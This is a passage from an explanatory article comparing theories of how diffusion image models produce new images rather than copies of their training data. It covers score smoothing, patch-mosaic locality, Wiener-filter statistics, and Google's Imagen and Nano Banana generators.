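| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

The outward pull on the point at 0.5 is about 10 on the ramp, compared with 25 under the exact score. The point isn't pulled all the way to a training example because the ramp widens as the noise falls. By t = 0.005 the point has moved to 0.60, while the edge of the ramp has moved from 0.72 to 0.86. The point stays 70 per cent of the way from the centre to the edge throughout. When the noise reaches zero, so does δ, and the ramp fills the whole gap, leaving the point at 0.70.

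A gentler slope would not be enough without this widening. If δ stayed at 0.28 while the noise fell, by the same equation the point would reach the edge of the ramp at about t = 0.003 and then move to +1.

In the blog post, Chen calls the space between the examples an "interpolation zone" but doesn't mention how few particles end up there in the case the paper proves.

### Most samples are still copies

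In the paper's solution, some finished samples land exactly at −1, some land exactly at +1, and the rest are spread smoothly between them. The paper gives formulas for the probability of landing exactly on each point but no percentages, so the percentages below are calculated from those formulas.

Chen starts the smoothed flow from the noised training set, so each point begins as one of the two examples plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation √t. A point lands on the ramp only if the noise moves it more than κ standard deviations towards the other example. For κ = 2, this happens to 2.3 per cent of points, and the other 97.7 per cent end exactly on a training example.

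A smaller κ would give more new samples, but Proposition 1, Chen's result that the smoothed score is nearly as smooth as possible for its accuracy, sets a minimum. It requires F(κ) to be no larger than the permitted error ε, where

F(κ) = 2 ∫ (u − κ)² φ(u) du, with u running from κ to infinity

and φ is the standard bell curve. At the proposition's upper limit of ε = 0.015, the smallest κ is about 1.91, so at most 2.8 per cent of samples are new.

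This limit is slightly too strict. In the paper's Lemma 2, the error for two training points is half of F(κ), so κ could fall to about 1.66 and the share of new samples could rise to 4.8 per cent. In a long row of evenly spaced examples, nearly every example has a gap on both sides, which doubles the original limit to about 5.6 per cent.

There is no corresponding minimum share of new samples. Proposition 1 also applies at κ = 5, where about three samples in ten million would be new, so a score can be nearly optimal in Chen's sense and still produce copies almost every time.

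The new samples also tend to stay close to the training points. With κ = 2 and the smoothed flow starting at t = 0.02, they lie on average about 0.07 from the nearest training point, in a gap 2 wide. Only about three in a million of all samples land in the middle half of the gap. Starting at t = 0.1 raises the average distance to about 0.3 but barely changes the share of new samples.

The paper proves that the new samples have some probability of landing anywhere in the gap. It also bounds how badly the actual output matches an even spread over the gap, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is infinite for pure copying and finite with smoothing, but a finite value can still mean a poor match. Zero would be a perfect match, and for κ = 2 and t = 0.02 the bound is about 23.

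None of these numbers measures a trained image model, whose score could differ greatly from Chen's formula. But they show that the proved effect is much weaker than the one it is meant to explain, because image generators usually produce new pictures, while the formula mostly produces copies within its proved range. Chen's small networks smoothed more than the proposition covers, so the argument depends more on the experiments than on the theorem.

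### Slower along the line, but not towards it

With more than one coordinate, a generator can also go wrong by producing points off the line through the examples. Suppose the two training points lie on the horizontal axis of a space with many dimensions. The horizontal direction is the tangent direction, and every direction at right angles to it is a normal direction.

The exact score separates into these two parts. Its horizontal component is the same as before, with the abrupt change at the midpoint. In each normal direction, its component is −x/t, where x is the distance from the axis in that direction. This component is linear in x, so it adds nothing to Chen's penalty on bending, and smoothing does not change it.

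The distance from the axis therefore shrinks in proportion to √t, as it would without smoothing. For example, with κ = 2 again, a point starts at t = 0.02, 0.5 along the axis and 0.1 away from it. By t = 0.005, it has moved to 0.60 along the axis and 0.05 away from it. At zero noise, it is on the axis at 0.70.

Chen's blog post uses this to explain why new images need not be blurry. Smoothing slows the particles only along the data manifold, so they still reach it, though not necessarily at a training example. If it slowed them in every direction, they would stall in the noisy space around the manifold.

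Other ways of weakening the score lack this property. The paper discusses two: capping the score's size where noisy points are rare, and penalising its average size, which Baptista and colleagues studied. Both tend to weaken the normal pull as well as the tangent pull, so the output keeps some spread in every direction.

The result depends heavily on the line being straight. Any average of two points on a straight line is also on the line, so interpolation can't leave the manifold. On a curved manifold, a straight path between two examples leaves the manifold, and the normal part of the exact score is no longer perfectly straight.

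### From a line to circles and spheres

Chen first tested the full process on four examples spaced evenly along a straight line in a plane. Starting from 20,000 noisy points at t = 0.02, Chen ran the reverse flow with the exact score, the smoothed score and a score learned by a small network. All three brought the points onto the line at roughly the same rate. The exact score then gathered them at the four examples, while the other two left some between the examples. For the smoothed score, the distribution along the line closely matched the formula.

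This test used κ = 1.2, well below the 1.91 that Proposition 1 requires. At that value, the formula makes about 17 per cent of the samples new. The trained network behaved much more like this smoothed score than like the exact one, which is good evidence that the effect can be stronger than the theorem guarantees. But the network was trained on the kind of data for which Chen derived the formula.

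For curved data, Chen used the networks trained without weight decay on 4, 8 or 16 points around a circle. Their samples filled the gaps between neighbouring examples in nearly straight lines, forming a polygon rather than a circle. In a regular polygon with four sides, the middle of each side lies inside the circle by 29 per cent of the radius. This gap falls to about 8 per cent with eight sides and about 2 per cent with sixteen.

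So the model produces new points near the circle, as long as the examples are close enough together. Doubling the number of examples cuts the error to roughly a quarter on a circle, which has only one dimension. A manifold with many dimensions would need far more examples for the same improvement, because the gaps between them have to shrink in every direction along it.

In the last set of experiments, the examples came from part of a sphere's surface, placed in a space of 3 or 20 dimensions. Chen used 36 examples in a regular grid or 64 at random positions, and trained networks with two or three layers, again without weight decay. The plots show samples spreading between the examples along the surface. Chen judged this by eye, from a projection that flattens the sphere, and reported no measurement of the samples' distance from the surface.

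The 20-dimensional version is also an easier test than it sounds. Chen put the sphere in a randomly chosen three-dimensional subspace, so the examples don't vary in the other 17 directions. In those directions the exact score is a straight line, as in the flat case the theory already handles. The experiment shows that the effect persists when empty directions are added, but not that it persists when the surface curves through all 20 dimensions. A manifold of photographs presumably curves through many dimensions.

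### Why smoothing can follow a curve

In *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025) give a more general account of why smoothing favours the tangent directions. They take the exact score and replace its value at each point with an average over nearby points, instead of training a network to produce the smoothing.

The score is the gradient of the log density, so averaging the score over a window of fixed shape is the same as averaging the log density and then taking its gradient. Away from the manifold, the density is almost zero, so its logarithm is a huge negative number. The average of such numbers is also hugely negative, so the density there stays almost zero after smoothing.

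A bell curve shows the difference between smoothing a density and smoothing its logarithm. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, and averaging a parabola over a symmetrical window only lowers it by a constant, so rescaling gives back the same bell curve. Averaging the bell curve itself makes it wider. A classical method called kernel density estimation smooths the density itself by placing a small cloud of probability around each training example, which spreads probability off the manifold as well as along it.

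Farghly and colleagues proved that smoothing the log density in all directions gives exactly the same result as smoothing it only along the manifold if the manifold is flat, and a close result under certain conditions if it is curved. Their bound on the difference grows with K, the distance the smoothing extends towards or away from the manifold, and shrinks as the manifold's "reach" grows. The reach is the largest distance within which every point has a unique closest point on the manifold. For a sphere, it equals the radius.

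The theorem is restrictive because it requires enough training examples and smoothing that never changes a point's distance from the manifold by more than 1/96 of the reach. The smoothing limit is harder to meet for images, because Gaussian smoothing with standard deviation σ in each coordinate changes that distance by roughly σ times the square root of the number of normal directions. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels whose manifold has few dimensions, the change is about 55σ, so smoothing that looks slight in any one pixel can still exceed the limit.

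When Farghly and colleagues trained on examples from a circle, the error first fell and then rose as they increased the smoothing. With examples from a wavy circle, light smoothing produced samples that followed the waves, stronger smoothing produced a plain circle, and very strong smoothing gathered the samples at the centre. The same examples are therefore compatible with several manifolds, and the smoothing determines which one the generator fills in. This complicates Chen's phrase "the hidden data manifold", since a sparse training set may not determine a single manifold for the generator to discover.

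Their results on handwritten digits depended on how they represented the pictures. In one test, they used 100 pictures of the digit 4, each compressed by a neural network into 32 numbers. Moderate score smoothing produced new digits that still looked like 4s, whereas kernel density estimation degraded the digits before making them equally novel.

In pixel space, ordinary Gaussian smoothing worked much less well. For artificial images of a bright spot at different positions around a circle, its samples stayed only slightly closer to the manifold than those from kernel density estimation. For digits, too much smoothing blurred the images and made the quality score much worse. A smoothing window designed to follow the manifold worked better in both cases, but building one requires knowing where the manifold is.

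Farghly and colleagues conclude that smoothing the exact score "alone may not suffice" for highly curved manifolds. Real image manifolds tend to be highly curved, yet diffusion models trained on photographs still produce good new pictures. The researchers infer that something else must help, such as the network's architecture.

### The whole journey from noise

Chen's solution begins at a low noise level, and Farghly and colleagues analyse the smoothed density at one fixed level. *Diffusion Model's Generalization Can Be Characterized by Inductive Biases* (He, Qiu and Tao, 2026) covers the whole process, starting from pure noise. Instead of a hidden manifold, it uses a "ridge" calculated from the training examples. The ridge is the set of points where the log density of the noised training set is highest in the directions across the ridge but can still rise or fall along it, as height does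 on the crest of a mountain range.

They divide generation into three stages, in which a sample first moves near the ridge, then aligns with it, and finally slides along it towards a training example. They proved bounds on how far the sample ends from the ridge, which depend on the network's error in the normal directions, and on how far it ends from the training example, which depend on the error in the tangent directions. New and realistic samples therefore need a network that is accurate in the normal directions and inaccurate in the tangent ones.

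For two training points, He and colleagues calculated these errors for a network whose first layer has random, fixed weights. The error due to the network's limited size was entirely tangential, so a small network could place its samples very close to the line and still spread them along it. A larger network has less tangential error and copies the training points more. This supports Chen's separation of the two directions, but here the tangential error comes from the network's size, without weight decay.

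The weighting of noise levels in the training loss also affected where samples landed. In experiments with two training examples, samples gathered near the examples when the loss weighted low noise levels heavily, and spread along the line between them when it weighted those levels less. Two developers with the same network and training set could therefore get different amounts of novelty.

The paths between examples needn't be straight either. With three training points at the corners of a right-angled triangle, the samples followed a visibly bent ridge. He and colleagues also trained a model on the handwritten digits 4 and 8, compressed into 32 numbers each. The samples approached the ridge for most of the process, and their movement along it became negligible only near the end. This agrees with the proposed stages, but the test used compressed digits and a simple network, so it is weak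 evidence about photographs.

### What happens when the examples are pictures

Chen's paper credits the idea that smoothing the score produces new samples to *Closed-Form Diffusion Models*, by Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon (2023). They built an image generator that uses the training set directly, without a neural network to learn the score.

At each step, Scarvelis and colleagues make several slightly shifted copies of the noisy picture, use the exact score to calculate a best guess of the clean original from each copy, and average the guesses. At low noise, each guess is almost exactly one training picture. They proved that, as the steps become smaller, the finished samples approach plain averages of a fixed number of training pictures, where the same picture may be counted more than once.

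With examples at −1 and +1 and four shifted copies, the only possible results are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Chen's smoothed score can produce any value between −1 and +1. In both cases a new sample is a blend of training examples, and its quality depends on what those examples are.

Scarvelis and colleagues tested their generator on butterfly photographs from a Smithsonian collection, at 128 by 128 pixels, against a standard diffusion model that had trained for more than five hours on a graphics processor. Their generator did better on two automatic measures of image quality. It took 0.41 seconds per picture on a laptop, while the diffusion model took 1.20 seconds on the graphics processor. Its butterflies had softer details, as one would expect from averaged images.

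The butterfly photographs are well aligned, so a wing in one mostly overlaps a wing in another. Scarvelis and colleagues don't expect averaging to suit most real images, because the average of two ordinary photographs usually doesn't look like a photograph. For human faces, they trained a network to compress the pictures into codes, then averaged the codes and turned the results back into pictures. The resulting faces were plausible and varied, including some with hats and glasses, but their quality was lower than that of the best diffusion models. The researchers also had to discard samples whose codes were identical to training codes, so smoothing had not eliminated copying here either.

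Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026), in *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, looked for smoothing in networks trained on photographs, using 1,000 pictures of pet cats and 200 of caracals, a long-eared wild cat. For pairs of training pictures, they placed two noisy points close together between the pictures, moved both points one step with the same score, and measured how much farther apart they ended up. At low noise, the exact score moved the points much farther apart because it pulled each toward a different picture. The trained networks separated them much less, as an exact score does when it is deliberately smoothed.

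This is closer to Chen's hypothesis than any of Chen's own experiments, because it concerns photographs. But the standard network trained on these 1,200 pictures still reproduced them. A network can therefore learn a score much smoother than the exact one and still copy its training images, as Chen's formula mostly does at κ = 2. Whether a network copies depends on how much the score is smoothed and at which noise levels, and Chen's theory predicts neither for an image network.

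Zhou and colleagues then deliberately smoothed the scores, by giving more weight to training pictures other than the nearest one, and trained networks to learn the smoothed scores. On the cats, this produced new animals, including a grey one with a caracal's face and short ears. On CIFAR-10, the standard model had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 6.49, where lower is better. Strong smoothing over the 100 nearest pictures, with nearness measured pixel by pixel, raised the distance to 50.81.

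When they chose the 100 neighbours with a network trained to recognise images, the same strength of smoothing gave a score of 7.96. They attribute the difference to the shape of the manifold, which they consider much more curved when distances are measured in pixels. Smoothing keeps the results near the manifold when the pictures have similar content, but can push them off it when the similarity is in pixel values. In Chen's straight-line setting, the two kinds of similarity can't differ, so the theory doesn't have to explain how a network would blend the right pictures.

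### What Chen leaves for later work

Chen acknowledges many of these gaps. The theory still needs to be extended to examples with general or random spacing, complicated manifolds and other types of diffusion model. Practical networks have more complex architectures than the two-layer networks Chen analysed, and training may regularise them in more complex ways. Chen also says other forms of smoothing and regularisation deserve study.

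The theorems also treat the training set as fixed and assume nothing about where it came from. They show where the new points lie relative to the examples, but they can't show that those points resemble further examples from the same source. For photographs, that would mean showing that a point between two photos of cats is a believable photo of a third cat. The paper contains no experiment on photographs, and its largest training set has 64 points with 20 coordinates each.

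## Other explanations tested on image networks

Chen's theory treats each picture as a single point and ignores how its pixels are arranged. Kamb and Ganguli's theory is based on that arrangement and explains new images as mosaics of small patches from many training pictures. They tested it on networks trained on small pictures, including photographs.

One explanation concerns convolutional networks, which clean a noisy picture by passing small filters over it. These networks have two restrictions. The first is locality, which means that the correction to each pixel depends only on a neighbourhood around it. The second is equivariance, which means that the network applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the noisy picture shifts the corrections by the same amount. Either restriction prevents the network from learning the exact score.

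### From copied pictures to mixed patches

With the exact score, every pixel uses the same weights for the training images, so they all move toward the same training image. Kamb and Ganguli calculated the most accurate score that a network could learn under each restriction.

If equivariance is the only restriction, the best score is the exact score for a larger training set that contains every training image shifted to every possible position. A 32-by-32-pixel image has 1,024 such positions. The generator still copies training images, but it can shift the copies sideways, up or down.

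Locality has a much larger effect. Each pixel now has to guess for itself which training image it came from, using only the patch of the noisy picture around it. With Chen's noising process, the score at pixel p becomes

sₚ(x, t) = [w₁ₚ(y₁ₚ − xₚ) + … + wₙₚ(yₙₚ − xₚ)] / t

where xₚ and yₖₚ are the colours of pixel p in the noisy picture and in training image k. The weight wₖₚ has the same formula as in the exact score, except that it uses the distance between two patches centred on p instead of the distance between two whole pictures.

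As the noise falls, each pixel still settles on a single training image. But distant pixels depend on different patches, so one corner of the picture may match a photograph of a ship while the opposite corner matches a photograph of a horse.

Under both restrictions, the formula also can't use a pixel's position, so it compares the patch around each pixel with patches from every position in every training image. The 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 contain about 51 million such patches. A pixel near the top of a new image can therefore be based on a patch from the bottom of a training image.

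Kamb and Ganguli proved that, if the process settles down as the noise reaches zero, each pixel in the finished picture has exactly the colour of the central pixel of one training patch. That patch is the one that most closely resembles the pixel's surroundings. They call such pictures "locally consistent patch mosaics".

Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The exact score can produce only those two pictures, while the local score can produce any black and white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of the 3 by 3 square around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this rule. In a 32 by 32 pixel picture that wraps around at the edges, colouring each of the 16 pairs of columns black or white gives 65,536 valid pictures, and many more aren't striped.

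### Predicting individual pictures

A formula can produce new pictures that differ from a real network's, so Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. They used 100 noise samples for each network. They trained U-Nets and ResNets, a simpler kind of convolutional network, on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10 and the CelebA faces.

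The table gives the median r², which measures how well one picture predicts the pixels of the other. A value of 1 is a perfect match. The "copying" columns show how well the exact score, which returns a training image, predicted the same pictures.

| Training set | ResNet, patch theory | ResNet, copying | U-Net, patch theory | U-Net, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
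| Fashion-MNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

For every network in the table, the patch theory beat copying on at least 92 per cent of the pictures. The copying columns show that r² is a lenient measure. On Fashion-MNIST, a training image reached 0.80 just by having roughly the right shape in the right place. The results on CIFAR-10 are therefore more impressive than those on Fashion-MNIST.

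The theory takes an important quantity, the size of the patches, from the network whose behaviour it is meant to explain. At each noise level, Kamb and Ganguli chose the size that best matched the trained network's corrections. The patches start large and shrink to 3 by 3 pixels for the last few steps. This tuning doesn't explain the close match, because a short list of patch sizes couldn't encode a hundred different pictures.

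The match also depends on how many steps the network uses to remove the noise. The networks in the table used 150 steps, while the formula used 20. When the U-Net also used 20, its median on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.90 to 0.82. Kamb and Ganguli have no theoretical explanation for this.

Most real networks aren't perfectly equivariant, because they fill the space beyond the edge of a picture with zeros. Zeros in a pixel's neighbourhood give the network information about the pixel's position. The theory accounts for this by matching patches at an edge only with training patches at the same distance from that edge. The edges matter a good deal. When ResNets were trained on digits with wrap-around edges instead of zeros, both the networks and the theory produced something closer to texture than to digits.

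The U-Net trained on CelebA used position even far from the edges, probably because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in all the photographs. A formula with locality but no equivariance predicted its faces better, with a median of 0.90 instead of 0.85. The ResNet couldn't use position far from the edges because each of its corrections depends on at most 17 by 17 pixels, so in the middle of the picture it has no information about the edges.

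### Why some pictures have too many limbs

The networks trained on Fashion-MNIST sometimes generated trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. In the examples that Kamb and Ganguli show, the formula produced the same errors when given the same noise.

The theory attributes these errors to excessive locality late in the process, when the patches are less than about five pixels across. The left, middle and right of a pair of trousers can each become a convincing leg because no patch is large enough to show how many legs there are. Kamb and Ganguli attribute both novelty and inconsistency to the same mechanism. Distant regions develop independently, so they can follow different training pictures, but they can also form an extra leg.

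Wang and Pehlevan suggest that networks draw finger joints badly because training stopped before they had learned fine detail. That is a different kind of error from drawing a third leg, which can be as sharp as the other two.

### Is a patch mosaic a collage?

In Creative Bloq, May took Google's result as evidence against the idea that image generators are collage machines. Kamb and Ganguli's theory seems to support that idea, since it traces every pixel of a new picture to a pixel in a training picture.

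In the theory, a patch serves mainly for comparison, and the finished picture takes only the colour of the patch's central pixel, whereas an artist making a collage moves the whole piece. Each neighbouring pixel has its own patch, which may come from a different training image. At high noise, many patches influence a pixel at once, and one gradually comes to dominate as the noise falls.

A mosaic also differs from a double exposure of two whole pictures. Each pixel in a finished mosaic follows a single patch, so edges can stay sharp, and different regions can draw on any number of training images.

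The formula searches the whole training set at every step, but a trained network no longer has access to the training pictures and uses only its adjustable settings. The experiments show that the two procedures produce similar pictures, but not that the network contains a library of patches.

Still, the comparison with collage has some basis. Neighbouring pixels that all follow the same training image at matching positions reproduce a piece of it. Kamb and Ganguli expect a finished picture to roughly resemble parts of training images at scales smaller than the patch, and they compare the whole to a "patchwork quilt". The final patches are 3 by 3 pixels, so such a part might be a short stretch of edge or a bit of texture that thousands of photographs share. The larger patches used earlier could leave larger resemblances.

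May is right that these generators don't paste fragments together, but Chen's mathematics doesn't show this. It treats every picture as a single point, so it can't be used to draw conclusions about fragments.

### Does the theory show how new pictures arise?

In *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, Chen argues that Kamb and Ganguli's result doesn't show how a model generates new samples, only that any new samples will obey the consistency rules that the network's architecture imposes. Chen adds that the result is limited to images and convolutional networks, whereas score smoothing can produce new samples with much simpler networks.

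As Chen describes, the theorem about finished pictures assumes that the process settles down and then specifies what the result must look like. But the theory also provides a score for every noise level. Following that score from random noise produces a new picture without training a network, which is how Kamb and Ganguli made their predictions. The theory can therefore predict which picture a network will make from a given sample of noise, which it couldn't do if it only described pictures that already existed.

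*Efficient and Training Free Single Image Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the same idea in a generator that uses an exact formula for the noisy patches of a single picture. The generator produces new images based on that picture without any training, and their quality is similar to or better than that of images from a network trained for eight hours.

Chen's point about the patch theory's limited scope is fairer. Locality doesn't apply to Chen's two-point example, because each data point is a single number with no neighbouring pixels. The patch theory therefore can't explain why Chen's small networks produce points in the gap. But Chen's theory makes no predictions about individual photographs.

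A more serious gap in the patch theory is that it doesn't explain why the patches that best fit a U-Net become very small. The U-Net's architecture doesn't force it to use small patches, since its corrections can depend on the entire picture.

### Locality from the training pictures

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the locality comes from the training images. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours, so a pixel's neighbours help a network remove noise from it, while distant pixels usually add little.

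They began with the best possible linear denoiser, called the Wiener filter. It splits a noisy picture into independent patterns of variation and multiplies each one by

v / (v + t)

where v is the variance of that pattern in the training set and t is the variance of the noise. Suppose one pattern has a variance of 1 and another a variance of 0.01. At t = 1, the filter keeps half of the first pattern and about 1 per cent of the second. At t = 0.01, it keeps 99 per cent of the first and half of the second.

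As in Wang and Pehlevan's study, the patterns with the largest variance are broad. At high noise, the filter keeps little besides these patterns, so each pixel's cleaned value depends on a wide area. At low noise, the filter keeps almost everything, so the cleaned value depends mostly on the pixel's own noisy value. The neighbourhoods therefore shrink as the noise falls, even though the filter has no convolutional layers.

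Lukoianov and colleagues then measured which noisy pixels most influenced the centre of the cleaned picture. On CIFAR-10, these pixels formed similar neighbourhoods for a U-Net and a diffusion transformer, and both resembled the filter's. A transformer uses attention, which lets any part of a picture influence any other part, so its architecture doesn't impose locality. For a U-Net trained on carefully aligned faces, the neighbourhoods instead had complicated shapes that followed the features of the face, linking the two eyes, for example.

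In a further experiment, Lukoianov and colleagues added a letter W, tinted a random colour, to every CIFAR-10 picture and trained a new U-Net. Each W had a single tint, so any part of it helped to predict the rest. At low noise, the centre pixel of the network's output depended on a W-shaped region. This is strong evidence that a convolutional network can learn from the data which pixels to use. Architecture still sets limits, as the ResNet's 17 by 17 window shows. Lukoianov and colleagues accept that architecture affects the quality of the pictures, but they think its main role is to capture the locality already present in the data.

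They also used these statistics to calculate the neighbourhoods directly from the training set, put them into a patch formula without equivariance, and compared several formulas with trained U-Nets:

| Prediction from | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
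| A second trained U-Net | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

These r² values are averages over 128 pictures. The values for Kamb and Ganguli's formula are much lower than the original results, but the two tests aren't on the same scale. Lukoianov and colleagues used different networks, only ten generation steps, and a version of r² that is negative when a uniform picture of the average brightness would be a better prediction. Their value for the exact score on CIFAR-10 is −0.55, compared with 0.41 in the original test of a U-Net. In both tests, the patch formula is far better than copying on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, its advantage is small in the new test.

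The second U-Net differed from the first only in its random starting settings. It agreed with the first better than any formula did, by a wide margin on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The two networks therefore share much that none of these theories explains.

The Wiener filter also beat Kamb and Ganguli's formula on two further training sets, of animal faces and clothing. These results reflect how r² measures similarity as much as how good the theories are. A linear filter turns noise that follows a bell curve into pictures that also follow one, so it can't produce the sharp distinctions that separate a 4 from a 9. It can still get a high r² by reproducing the broad areas of light and dark.

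Lukoianov and colleagues' formula best predicts the networks' photographs, but it underestimates how new they are. On CIFAR-10, its pictures were on average only about half as far from the nearest training image as the trained network's pictures were. Its pictures were also closer to the training images on both sets of faces, but by a smaller margin.

*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a parallel patch theory that combines many local denoisers to imitate a network. Niedoba and colleagues report that the resulting pictures look similar to the network's and that the error is lower than with earlier methods. In Lukoianov and colleagues' comparison, this theory did better than Kamb and Ganguli's on CIFAR-10 (0.52) but worse on CelebA-HQ (0.73).

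### Attention and the picture as a whole

Many image generators combine convolution with attention, which violates the assumptions of the patch theory. Kamb and Ganguli still tested their formula on a publicly available U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR-10. They reused the ResNet's patch sizes instead of fitting new ones. The formula's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for copying.

Most often, the network's picture showed a recognisable object but still strongly resembled the mosaic, as though attention had carved the object out of it. In many of these pictures, the network had sharpened one region into a foreground object and smoothed the rest into a background. Other pictures were either incoherent and closely matched the mosaic, or showed a clear object and looked little like the mosaic.

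The remaining errors can also follow the mosaic. In one example from Kamb and Ganguli, the network with attention produced a dog with three eyes whose positions matched features in the formula's picture. The theory thus accounts for part of the layout but doesn't explain how attention turns it into a coherent dog.

The 2025 paper *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* examines when a generator needs information from the whole picture. It divides generation into an early phase and a late phase, separated by a narrow transition. Local denoisers can work in both phases but necessarily fail during the transition, when distant parts of the picture have to be consistent with each other. Experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, located this transition. Attention would plausibly help there, although handwritten digits are a very simple test.

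Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, studied the early steps of image generation in convolutional networks. They used a method from physics that describes behaviour over long distances with a few numbers and leaves out small-scale detail. For simple symmetrical data, the theory predicts that each pixel at first drifts towards the average of its neighbours, so that statistical dependence between pixels spreads outwards roughly as heat does. In a toy example and on MNIST, the dependence between two pixels grew as predicted. The theory describes the early steps more simply than a sum over millions of patches does, but it doesn't predict individual pictures.

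### Networks trained on different pictures

An earlier experiment poses a problem for any theory that ties a new picture to particular training images. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2024), Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues split a collection of photographs into two sets with no pictures in common and trained a network on each. When the sets were small, each network reproduced its training pictures, but when they were large enough, the two networks learned nearly the same score and produced nearly the same new pictures from the same noise.

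If a new face were a point between two particular training faces, the two networks should have produced different faces, because they were trained on different examples. Chen's theory could fit this result only if both training sets covered the data manifold so densely that the choice of examples hardly mattered.

The patch theory explains this result more easily, because two large collections of faces share few whole pictures but many similar small patches. Lukoianov and colleagues' explanation fits too, since the average brightness of each pixel and the correlations between pixels would be almost the same in both sets.

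Kadkhodaie and colleagues attributed the result to the networks' bias towards patterns that adapt to the contours and smooth regions of each picture. This goes beyond the Wiener filter, which applies the same patterns to every picture. Lukoianov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their theory, which assumes that a pixel's neighbourhood doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

### Which explanations fit together

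A network's score can be both smoothed and local. Kamb and Ganguli's formula switches abruptly from one patch to another at low noise, just as the exact score switches between whole images. A real network might soften those switches, which would make it interpolate between similar patches instead of whole images. Kamb and Ganguli trained their networks without weight decay, so it can't have caused the novelty in their experiments, but smoothing from other causes may have contributed.

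The two theories do differ on which effect produces most of the novelty in photographs, and on this question the evidence favours locality. Kamb and Ganguli's formula predicts individual pictures from trained networks, and Chen has no comparable test. Locality also fits the timing better. When Lukoianov and colleagues fitted the formula to their own U-Net on CIFAR-10, the best patch covered the whole picture for the first three of ten steps, then shrank at each later step, from 29 pixels across to 3. Distant regions can therefore begin to follow different training images while the picture is still very noisy. Bertrand and colleagues likewise found that a network has to depart from the exact rule early to make a new image, whereas Chen's theory concerns low noise, which comes late in the process.

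Kamb and Ganguli disagree with Lukoianov and colleagues about where locality comes from, but both groups use locality to explain how networks avoid copying. Their disagreement about equivariance is harder to settle. In Kamb and Ganguli's tests, adding equivariance improved the predictions for the CIFAR-10 ResNet from 0.90 to 0.95. Lukoianov and colleagues found no benefit from adding it to their formula.

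The theory of ridges from He and colleagues fits either explanation because it starts from the network's error, whatever caused it. For networks whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, they can also separate the error due to the architecture from the error due to unfinished training. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* cites their work as a sign that restrictions on the network may lead to richer behaviour than interpolation along straight lines.

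A patch mosaic could be an extreme case, because it may combine parts of dozens of photographs and so lie far from any ridge between a few of them. In He and colleagues' terms, the network would then have a large error in the normal directions, where accuracy is important in Chen's theory. That error could produce trousers with three legs, or a good picture that does not lie on any path between whole training images.

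## What happens in deployed image generators

Researchers tested score smoothing and the patch theory on small pictures, with networks that take no written prompts. Commercial generators are much larger and follow prompts, and neither theory can describe those that don't use diffusion.

### Which Google generators use diffusion

Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025), a short technical description, calls Imagen 4 a latent diffusion model, and an earlier Google report, *Imagen 3*, uses the same term for the previous version, Imagen 3. In latent diffusion, a separate network first compresses each picture into a shorter list of numbers. The diffusion model adds and removes noise in that list, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture.

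Chen's mathematics works for any list of numbers, so it can apply to codes as well as pixels. Compression may help, because blending codes tends to give better pictures than blending pixels, as Scarvelis and colleagues found with faces. Zhou and colleagues also expect the manifold of codes to be less curved than the manifold of pixels. The patch theory needs more adjustment, since one position in a code usually corresponds to a block of pixels.

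However, Google has been retiring Imagen. In the Firebase developer guide *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*, Google announced that all Imagen models would shut down as early as 17 August 2026, about a month after Chen's post. It told developers to switch to Nano Banana, the model family that Creative Bloq used to illustrate its article. Google has kept developing Nano Banana, and in November 2026 it moved its image editor, Google Pics, to a new version, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*.

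It is much less clear how Nano Banana makes its pictures. Google DeepMind's product page, *Nano Banana*, describes the models as "built on Gemini", Google's general-purpose AI. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers Nano Banana Pro, doesn't mention diffusion and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture. Its *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, on Nano Banana 2, likewise refers them to the Gemini 3 Flash card.

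Both documents give the size of an output image in tokens, the units in which language models process text. This suggests Gemini may produce an image as a sequence of tokens, but a diffusion model could still turn those tokens into pixels. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture as a transformer based on Gemini 3 Flash plus an "undisclosed rendering model".

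The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Nano Banana Pro also plans an image before rendering it, checking details such as lighting and camera angle, and contrasted this with standard diffusion models. Even if the renderer uses diffusion, some of what is new in a picture could come from the planning, which Chen's theory doesn't cover.

### What a prompt changes

A prompt narrows the set of training images that influence how the noisy picture is denoised. Kaiser and Kollmann write in *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) that the exact score for a given condition has the same form as the unconditional score, but includes only the training examples that meet the condition.

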